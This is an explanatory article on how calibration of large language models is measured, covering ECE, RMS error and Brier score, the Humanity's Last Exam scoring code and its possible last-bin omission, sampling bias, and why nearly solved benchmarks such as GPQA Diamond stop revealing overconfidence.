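# Measuring how well frontier AI models know what they know on very hard questions

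## What calibration means for a language model

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right at that level of confidence. Statisticians first studied it in forecasts made by people. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit the strict form to A. P. Dawid. In his 1982 description, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

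A large language model is a program that generates text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Its confidence in an answer is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence each and seven are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only four are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as a formula that later work on language models took over:

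$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

No finite test can measure calibration exactly, because confidence can take any value from 0% to 100% and most values will occur once or never. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence. The groups need to be large because chance can easily skew the results of small ones. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time.

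### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares a model's confidence with its accuracy at all levels of confidence. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often using ten ranges of equal width, and plot one point for each group, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. For example, if answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, their point lies 30 percentage points below the diagonal.

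*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) presents such diagrams for eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since replaced. Averaged over all question sets, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right on 79% of the questions.

The slope of the line matters as well as its height. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The line for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to the diagonal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a nearly flat line, so its stated confidence carried little information about whether an answer was right.

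Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each group contains. A point far from the diagonal may represent five answers or five hundred.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. Three hypothetical models, each answering 100 questions, show that a model can have one of these properties without the others.

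If Model A answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help a user identify the 30 wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration describes a whole set of answers and doesn't show which of them are right.

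Model B also gets 70 questions right. It gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then gives 50% confidence on the other 50 and gets 25 right. It is as accurate and as well calibrated as Model A, but far more useful, because the user can check the 50 answers it was less confident in.

Model C is the most accurate of the three and discriminates best, but it is the only one that is badly calibrated. It gets 80 questions right, all with 100% confidence, and 20 wrong, all with 90% confidence. Someone who knew this pattern could remove every wrong answer by discarding those below 100%. But someone who took the 90% literally would expect 18 of the 20 wrong answers to be right.

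A common argument for measuring calibration also depends on discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that if two models are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful because it flags its errors. But a model with that accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 90% confidence on every answer, and it would flag none of its errors.

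A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases of a model that always gives 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if every answer is wrong and 100% if every answer is right.

### The formulas

All the usual measures start from two numbers per answer: the confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $n$ answers, overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

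$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

A negative result means underconfidence. A model can score well on this measure if its average confidence is right, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, for example, a model guesses a person's age at death and gives the chance that the guess falls within a set number of years of the truth. With a margin of one year, confidence averaged 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Weighting the two settings equally gives an overconfidence of about 7 points, though average confidence was 25 points too high in the first setting and 12 points too low in the second.

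Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. It takes the gap in each group of answers without its sign and averages the gaps, weighting each group $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of right answers in the group and conf is the group's mean confidence. ECE is low when confidence is close to accuracy at each level of confidence. It does not measure discrimination, so a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Model A does.

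Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, gives it in this form:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so for the same groups the RMS error is never smaller than the average absolute gap (ECE), a relation that also appears in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Model C has a gap of zero on 80 answers and 90 points on the other 20, which gives an ECE of 18 points and an RMS error of 40. The choice of formula alone can therefore more than double the reported figure. Below, "calibration error" without a further label means the RMS version.

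The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

It rewards honest reporting. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model gives confidence $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. With a true chance of 70%, a confidence of 70% costs 0.21 on average and a confidence of 90% costs 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

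The Brier score also rewards discrimination, because it is the sum of the squared RMS calibration error and a term called refinement. (The sum is exact when all answers in a group share one confidence value.) Refinement is the average of $a(1-a)$ over the groups, where $a$ is a group's accuracy, and it shrinks as the groups get closer to all right or all wrong. The last measure, AUROC, captures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

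| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | 18 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 18 points |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0 | 40 points |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Model C has the best Brier score despite having the worst calibration, because its perfect separation of right from wrong answers outweighs its 40-point calibration error. Accuracy also affects the Brier score. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.25 when it is right half the time and about 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time, with no change in calibration or discrimination. A lower Brier score from one model to the next is therefore weak evidence of better calibration unless the other measures are reported alongside it.

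### Where the confidence number comes from

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model does not give a probability with each answer unless asked. Researchers obtain this probability in three ways.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and internally assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products (five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59), so researchers often correct for length. For multiple-choice questions, they can compare the probabilities of the answer letters instead. This comparison works less well for models that write out their reasoning first. Michael and colleagues found that once a model has written that the answer should be C, that text skews the probability of the letter C in the final answer.

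Stated confidence is the percentage a model writes when asked how sure it is. The prompt used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. The method suits almost any task, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that it also combines whether the model has some internal signal of its uncertainty with whether it puts that signal into words accurately. The percentages are also coarse. On LifeEval, 91% of those from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, against 61% for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

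Answer frequency is the share of repeated samples in which a model gives the same answer. If 14 of 20 attempts at a question end in the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. More attempts take more compute, and someone must decide which differently worded answers count as the same. A model that repeats one misconception in all 20 attempts gets a confidence of 100% in a wrong answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the name self-consistency for a method that combines answer frequency with stated confidence. It groups the attempts by answer, then averages the stated confidence within the largest group.

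An outsider can always obtain stated confidence and answer frequency from a closed commercial model, since both require only the text it returns. Token probabilities are available only if the developer releases them, and many do not. Michael and colleagues could get none from o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek's models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes stated confidence as especially useful when token probabilities are unavailable. Michael and colleagues were able to compare stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the ECEs were close. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher. Results from three older models are limited evidence that the two sources agree in general, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which a model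 did well on one and badly on the other.

Developers could answer this question for their own models, but they seldom publish the figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of what the public knows about the calibration of leading models therefore comes from the confidence percentages that the models write.

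### Do more capable models know better what they know?

Research gives reasons to expect larger models to be either better or worse calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models were better calibrated. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that deeper and wider image classifiers made fewer errors but had a higher expected calibration error. Their explanation was that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more capacity to do this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also tends to worsen calibration, even as accuracy rises.

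Recent comparisons do not resolve the disagreement, partly because the result depends on the measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude from Brier scores that the larger model of a generation is consistently better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (14 points against 11). Its Brier score was better because it was right more often and was better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, not because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

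Much of the evidence on harder questions comes from two tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe it in their 2026 paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. HLE measures RMS calibration error using the confidence that models state. SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and counts declining to answer separately from answering wrongly.

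It is unclear whether such tests can show a trend in calibration. The best models now score above 90% on older tests, which leaves few wrong answers to study, and HLE is hard because its questions were selected from those that earlier models had failed. A difference in measured calibration between two models may come from the models, the questions or the formula.

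## How a calibration error is computed, from prompt to score

On HLE, a model writes an answer and a confidence percentage, a second model grades the answer, and a short function computes the calibration error from the results. Seemingly minor rules in this process can change the error by tens of points.

### From the prompt to a graded answer

The prompt tells the model to write an explanation, then its answer, then its confidence between 0% and 100%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took this set-up for *Humanity's Last Exam* from Wei and colleagues' work on SimpleQA. Because the percentage comes last, it describes the model's confidence in an answer it has already argued for. For its public leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs runs each model on all 2,500 public questions. Where the developer allows it, Scale Labs sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model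 pick its most probable next token each time.

A judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares each response with the answer key. The judge's instructions appear on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of the UK government's public library of AI tests. The judge extracts the final answer, or writes "None" if it finds no exact answer. It must not try to solve the problem itself. It marks the answer right if it matches the key or, for numerical problems, is within a small margin of error. Finally, it copies the confidence stated in the response. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt can change the grade in edge cases, such as deciding how precise a number has to be.

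The last instruction to the judge matters most for calibration: "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available." If a model declines to answer and gives no percentage, the judge records a wrong answer with 100% confidence, which is the largest possible gap between confidence and correctness. The same happens when a response breaks off before its last line.

Suppose a model declines 500 of the 2,500 questions in this way and is perfectly calibrated on the other 2,000. The refusals alone give it a calibration error of $\sqrt{500/2500}$, or 45 points. If it had written "Confidence: 0%" under each refusal, its error would have been zero.

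Hazy Research's *hle*, another program for grading HLE, labels empty responses "not attempted" but still counts them as not correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that in many applications, withholding an answer may be better than giving it with low confidence, since some users ignore the warning. HLE's calibration error does not reward a model for withholding answers.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation creates a different problem, because a model could lower its calibration error by declining the questions on which it is badly calibrated. An evaluator can guard against both problems by reporting how many responses lacked a percentage and computing the error with and without them. Scale Labs' leaderboard doesn't report this count.

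### From graded answers to a score

The scoring function, calib_err, sorts the graded answers from least to most confident and splits them into groups of 100, called bins. Any leftover answers go into the last bin. The function then computes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin and combines the gaps with the RMS formula.

A hypothetical test with 300 answers gives three bins:

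| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least confident) | 100 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| 2 | 100 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 3 (most confident) | 100 | 95% | 55% | 40 points |

Each bin holds a third of the answers, so the calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2+30^2+40^2}{3}} = 30.1 \text{ points.}$$

Over all 300 answers, mean confidence is 68.3% and accuracy is 40%, so overconfidence is 28.3 points. The ECE is also 28.3 points because confidence exceeds accuracy in all three bins. A common software library would report the same value for these bins. Lightning AI's *calibration error* page documents a function that by default averages the absolute gaps over 15 bins.

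When many answers share the same confidence, as they do when models mostly give multiples of five, bins of equal size can separate those answers. If a model gives 90% on all 300 questions, the function still makes three bins, and which answers go in each bin depends on an order unrelated to confidence.

### Is beta a bin size or a smoothing parameter?

The function has a setting called beta, which defaults to 100. Published descriptions of the function conflict. In *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of HLE, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) call beta a smoothing parameter and write that their function follows the official HLE code. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes HLE's measure as using 20 bins of equal width.

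The history of the code supports neither description. Phan and colleagues took their implementation from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers co-written by Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of HLE. Scale Labs confirms that it keeps the default settings. *AugMix*, an earlier paper Hendrycks also co-wrote, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a copy of Hendrycks's function and describes its beta parameter as the "target bin size". *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether models stick to what they know when a user contradicts them, includes a rewritten version of the function, calib_err, with "bins of size" 50.

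Beta is therefore a bin size. The mislabelling does not affect Zhai and colleagues' results, since they also set beta to 100. But anyone who adjusts beta thinking it is a smoothing parameter will unknowingly change the number of bins.

### Does the code leave out the most confident answers?

In the PyTorch-OOD copy, the loop that adds up the gaps runs over `range(len(bins) - 1)`. In Python, this covers every bin except the last, which holds the most confident answers. The function still divides by the total number of answers, so the missing bin counts as if it had no gap at all. In the example with 300 answers, the calibration error falls from 30.1 points to

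$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2+30^2}{3}} = 19.4 \text{ points.}$$

The *AssertBench* version covers every bin. Neither version is HLE's own script, so it is unsettled whether HLE's script does the same, but some published HLE scores are hard to explain if it does.

An RMS calibration error can never be smaller than overconfidence, because overconfidence is the weighted average of the same gaps with their signs kept. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, published mean confidence, accuracy and calibration error on HLE for four models. Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives the fourth column:

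| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 85.0 points | 83 points |
| o3-mini | 96% | 13.4% | 82.6 points | 80 points |
| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 58.9 points | 57 points |
| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 34.7 points | 34 points |

Rounding could explain the figures for o3 but not those for the other three models. A missing last bin fits the figures for o1 and o3-mini well. HLE has 25 bins, and if all had the same gap, leaving one out would multiply the error by $\sqrt{24/25}$. For o1 that gives 83.3 points. Han and colleagues gave o3-mini only the questions without images, about 2,150 of them, so its last bin would hold about 150 answers, and leaving that bin out would give an error of 79.7 points.

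However, a missing bin doesn't explain every figure in the same source. For comparison, Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100. With o3's accuracy, this should give an error of about 41 points if every bin counts and about 38 if the last one is missing, but they report 36. Some answers do seem to be missing from the total, most likely those in the last bin, but confirming this would require HLE's script and the data behind these scores.

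Omitting the last bin would lower o1's calibration error on the full HLE by about two points. The drop would be larger for a model whose most confident answers are much worse calibrated than the rest. The omission would also exclude up to 100 responses that state no confidence percentage, because the judge assigns them 100% confidence, which puts them in the last bin.

Shorter tests could lose a much larger share of their answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of whether models can prove research-level results in theoretical computer science, applied HLE's released implementation to 398 answers with beta set to 40. That makes nine bins, and if the loop skips the last one, the score omits 78 answers, about a fifth of the total.

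If a model's published calibration error is smaller than the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy by more than rounding can explain, the calculation has left something out.

### How chance inflates the error

Even if every bin counts, a perfectly calibrated model will almost never score zero. Suppose it gives 50% confidence on 100 questions. The typical difference between its accuracy and 50%, measured as a standard deviation, is

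$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. At 95% confidence it is about 2 points. Squaring the gaps removes their signs, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The measured error is therefore too high on average, which statisticians call an upward bias.

For $n$ answers in $M$ bins, with accuracy near $a$ throughout, the average squared result is approximately

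$$(\text{measured error})^2 \approx (\text{true error})^2 + \frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}.$$

A longer test reduces this bias only if it puts more answers in each bin. With 100 answers in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model at 50% accuracy would have a calibration error of about 5 points whether the test had 2,500 questions or 25,000.

The next table applies the formula at 50% accuracy:

| True error | Measured with bins of 100 | Measured with bins of 25 |
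|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 5 points | 7.1 points | 11.2 points |
| 10 points | 11.2 points | 14.1 points |
| 40 points | 40.3 points | 41.2 points |

Chance therefore adds almost nothing to errors of 40 points or more, which are common on HLE, but it matters when models are nearly calibrated. With bins of 100, two models with true errors of 0 and 5 points would score only about 2 points apart on average.

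### What happens on a test with 198 questions

Larger bins reduce the effect of chance but can hide real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is an extreme case. The questions fill only one group of 100, so the function puts all the answers into a single bin. The calibration error is then the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

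Suppose a model gives 60% confidence on 99 of these questions and gets 89 right, then gives 90% confidence on the other 99 and gets 59 right. It is about 30 points too cautious on the first half and 30 points too confident on the second. Its mean confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 74.7%, so the single bin gives a calibration error of 0.3 points. Two bins of 99 would give an error of 30 points. If the loop also skips the last bin, it skips the only one, and the function returns zero for any set of answers.

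Using many small bins does not solve the problem on such a short test. If 20 bins all contain answers, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 7 points at 95% accuracy and about 16 points at 50%. Equal-width bins are also a problem because models often use only a small part of the confidence scale. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that most confidence values from one common type of image classifier fell into one or two of 15 equal-width bins. Using 15 bins understated the calibration error for some combinations of classifier and data.

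### Ways to reduce the bias

Ananya Kumar and colleagues examined both problems in 2019. For an image classifier, the measured error kept rising as they used more bins, which meant that the coarser bins had been hiding part of it. They also analysed a correction for the upward bias, which subtracts from each squared gap the amount that chance would be expected to add:

$$\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}$$

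In the example with 300 answers, the correction changes the calibration error only from 30.1 to 29.8 points. But a 5-point gap in a bin with 50% accuracy drops to about zero, as it should, because chance alone explains a gap of that size. Kumar and colleagues showed that, with this correction, the number of answers needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. Their code library, *verified calibration*, includes the corrected estimate. The correction cannot recover errors that cancel within a bin, so it would not help with the single bin on GPQA Diamond.

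In a 2022 paper, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating answers from models whose true calibration they knew. In one simulation, they drew many samples of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated model, and the usual binned ECE averaged well above zero. The ECE was less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal width, which supports HLE's choice.

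They also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins. The evaluator keeps adding bins of equal size as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next more confident one. This assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which can fail on very hard questions. Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy on HLE. For such a model, the rule could stop after very few bins, and the result would again hide errors that cancel.

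Some methods do without bins. Kernel smoothing estimates accuracy at each confidence level from nearby answers, giving the closest ones the most weight. The evaluator must still decide how far "nearby" extends. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* points out that this choice involves the same trade-off as bin width, since a wide range averages out chance but blurs real differences. The paper instead recommends a cumulative measure, which keeps a running total of confidence minus outcome, from the least to the most confident answer, divided by the number of answers. One version of the score is this total's largest distance from zero.

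For the model with 198 answers, the running total falls to about −15 points halfway through, then climbs back almost to zero. The cumulative score is therefore about 15 points, compared with 0.3 points from the single bin. This score is not comparable with an RMS error, because each gap counts in proportion to the share of answers it affects. For example, if a model is 30 points too cautious on half its answers, the total moves by 15 points.

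### Error bars

Scale Labs' leaderboard includes intervals for accuracy but not for calibration error. Its top entry has an accuracy of 54.80% ± 1.94 points and a calibration error of 39. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy and uses the intervals to decide which models it can distinguish.

An evaluator can compute the missing confidence interval with a bootstrap, which the *verified calibration* library offers. The evaluator draws 2,500 questions at random from the test's 2,500, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the calibration error. They do this a thousand or more times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

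When the calibration error is large and the confidence values are held fixed, its standard error can be approximated without simulation as $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, the same formula as for accuracy. The margin of error is then about 2 points on HLE for a model with 50% accuracy, and about 6 points in the example with 300 answers. Differences of one or two points between models on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

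Bootstrapping the uncorrected error tends to give values that are too high when the true error is small, because each resample adds sampling noise to what the original test already had. A perfectly calibrated model at 50% accuracy scores about 5 points on the original test and about 7 on a typical resample, so the interval can lie entirely above the true value of zero. Resampling the corrected estimate avoids most of this problem. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an alternative for squared gaps. Its method sets negative estimates to zero and produces an interval that never extends below zero and includes zero only if the estimate is small enough.

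Zhai and colleagues asked each model every question five times. The resulting 12,500 answers to 2,500 questions are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may do so all five times. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole questions and keep their attempts together. Software can also mishandle repeated attempts. Until December 2025, the UK government's library stored confidence where it was not combined across attempts, and its developers changed this so that the calibration error would be correct.

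These intervals describe only how much the result might have changed with a different sample of similar questions. They don't account for mistakes by the judge or in the answer key.

### Binned errors and the Brier score

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that the ranking of methods for improving the calibration of image classifiers depended on the measure used. Rankings were more stable when the measure used equal-sized bins and squared gaps, as HLE's does.

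The Brier score requires no choice of bins, which makes it attractive for short tests. The model with 198 answers has a Brier score of 0.26. It would have scored 0.19 if it had given 75% confidence on every question, so the Brier score reflects errors that the single bin hid. But it cannot replace a calibration error, because it also depends on accuracy and discrimination. Publishing the confidence and grade for every answer would let others compute either measure, with whatever bins and treatment of refusals they prefer.

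Calibration error depends on the questions asked, whatever formula is used to compute it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* stresses that calibration is a property of a model's confidence on a particular set of questions. If Model A from the first section kept giving 70% confidence on an easier test and got 95% of the answers right, its calibration error would rise from zero to 25 points.

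## Why nearly solved tests stop measuring calibration

High accuracy limits how much overconfidence a test can show. When a model gets nearly every question right, complete confidence in every answer nearly matches its accuracy, so it can look well calibrated even if it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

### The limit set by accuracy

Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so with accuracy $a$ written as a fraction,

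$$\text{overconfidence} \le 1-a.$$

A model that always gives 100% confidence reaches this limit. Its calibration error is about 97 points at 3% accuracy, 45 points at 55% and 4 points at 96%. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so its self-knowledge is the same in all three cases. A chart of its calibration error across generations would still show large, steady improvement.

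The first HLE results were at the low end of this range. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 80 points together with accuracy below 10%, and took the combination as strong evidence of hallucination. Those models were overconfident, since an error that large requires high confidence in answers that are mostly wrong. But the same confidence on a nearly solved test would have produced calibration errors of a few points.

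A nearly solved test can still reveal underconfidence, because a model's average confidence can fall below its accuracy by as much as the accuracy itself. A model that gets 96% of its answers right can be at most 4 points overconfident but up to 96 points underconfident.

The RMS calibration error can exceed the limit on overconfidence. For Model C from the first section, the limit was 20 points and the calibration error was 40. If no group is underconfident, the RMS error is at most $\sqrt{1-a}$, or 20 points at 96% accuracy. A model would come close to 20 only if it gave nearly all its wrong answers the same high confidence and rarely gave that confidence to right ones.

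### Two models that both score 96%

Suppose Models D and E each answer 500 questions and get 480 right. Model D gives 99% confidence every time but is right 96% of the time, so its calibration error is 3 points. Model E gives 70% confidence on 60 questions, which include 18 of its 20 errors, so it gets exactly 70% of them right. It gives 99.5% confidence on the other 440 and gets 438 right, which is about 99.5%. Its calibration error is less than a tenth of a point.

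The two calibration errors differ by only 3 points, though only Model E knows where it is weak. Someone who checks its 60 doubtful answers will find 18 of the 20 errors. Checking 60 of Model D's answers at random would turn up two or three. (These figures group the answers by stated confidence. HLE's bins of 100 would give about 3.5 points for Model D and half a point for Model E.)

Three points is also not much compared with random sampling error. At 96% accuracy, the margin of error on overconfidence is about 1.7 points with 500 questions and 2.7 points with 198.

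### How few errors remain

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, on which experts with PhDs score 65%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3%, or about 7 wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Vals AI's September 2026 table, *GPQA Diamond*, with 95.45%, or 9 wrong answers. Errors have fallen quickly. In the same table, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o got about 91 questions wrong, o1 got 53 and o3 about 32.

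Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September because models had saturated it.

Seven errors are enough to expose gross overconfidence. A calibrated model that gave 99% confidence on all 198 questions would make about two errors on average, and seven or more less than 1% of the time. But seven errors give very little information about how accuracy varies with confidence, because spreading them over five confidence levels leaves only one or two per level.

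The wrong answers on a nearly solved test are also too few to measure discrimination well. AUROC can be computed by finding, for each wrong answer, the share of right answers that had higher confidence, and then averaging those shares. With seven wrong answers, each accounts for a seventh of the result, so AUROC would fall by 0.14 if one of them moved from the lowest confidence to the highest. A single mistake in the answer key could have an effect of that size.

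At a given score, a longer test leaves more errors to study. The next table is for a hypothetical model that scores 96% on each of four tests. MMLU is an older multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GSM8k is a set of simple mathematics problems.

| Test | Questions | Wrong answers at 96% accuracy | Margin of error on overconfidence | Largest possible overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
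| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 8 | ±2.7 points | 4 points |
| GSM8k | 1,319 | 53 | ±1.1 points | 4 points |
| HLE | 2,500 | 100 | ±0.8 points | 4 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 562 | ±0.3 points | 4 points |

MMLU is long enough that its 562 errors would be plenty for a reliability diagram or an AUROC. But a test's length doesn't change the limit on its overconfidence figure, which for MMLU could still only fall between 0 and 4 points.

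Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a lower bound on how precisely anyone can estimate ECE. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the smallest reliable difference is

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers, $n$ is the number of questions and $L$ is how steeply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With $L$ set to 1, Wang gives GPQA Diamond a floor of 13.6 points. That figure assumes that models get half the questions wrong, which has not been true of the leading ones for some time. At 96.3% accuracy the floor drops to 5.7 points.

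The limit on overconfidence has dropped much further than the floor, from 50 points to 3.7, so the lower floor does not make the test more useful. By this formula, the floor exceeds the limit once the error rate is below $1/\sqrt{n}$. That happens at about 93% accuracy on GPQA Diamond and at 98% on a test with 2,500 questions.

These thresholds are rough because the theorem establishes how the floor changes with the number of questions and errors, but not its exact height. It also describes the worst case, in which the gap may vary in a complicated way across confidence levels. A simple pattern, such as a model that is always 99% confident, is easier to detect. Wang also shows that evaluators can lower the floor to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, or 1.4 points for GPQA Diamond at current scores, by choosing which answers to grade according to the model's confidence. However, this requires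 a large pool of questions to choose from, and GPQA Diamond has only 198.

Models now make few errors on new tests as well. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Epoch AI judged that many classic tests in science, mathematics and coding were saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

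### Scale AI's study of o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI compared four OpenAI models on a hard test and a nearly solved one. OpenAI has since replaced all four, but the results show how the problem appears in real models on both kinds of test.

On HLE, o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors than earlier models, and Han and colleagues wanted to know whether the two models were really better calibrated. They compared the models with random confidence numbers and also tested the models on GSM8k questions, using its larger training set to get more data.

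| Model | HLE error | HLE error with random confidence | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k mean confidence | GSM8k error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |

On HLE, three of the models did far worse than random numbers, and o3 did about as well as random numbers. o3's confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, whereas o1 gave high confidence on most questions. Since o3's reliability diagram had no clear slope, Han and colleagues concluded that its error was lower because its confidence was more spread out, and so lower on average. On a test where models are mostly wrong, lower confidence reduces the error whether or not the model knows which answers are wrong.

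The comparison with random numbers doesn't rule out a little self-knowledge. o3's mean confidence on HLE was 55%, further from its 20.3% accuracy than the random numbers' mean of 50%. That alone should have made o3's error larger than the random numbers' error, but it was 2 points smaller. Either o3's confidence was less spread out than the random numbers, or it contained some information too weak to see in the diagram.

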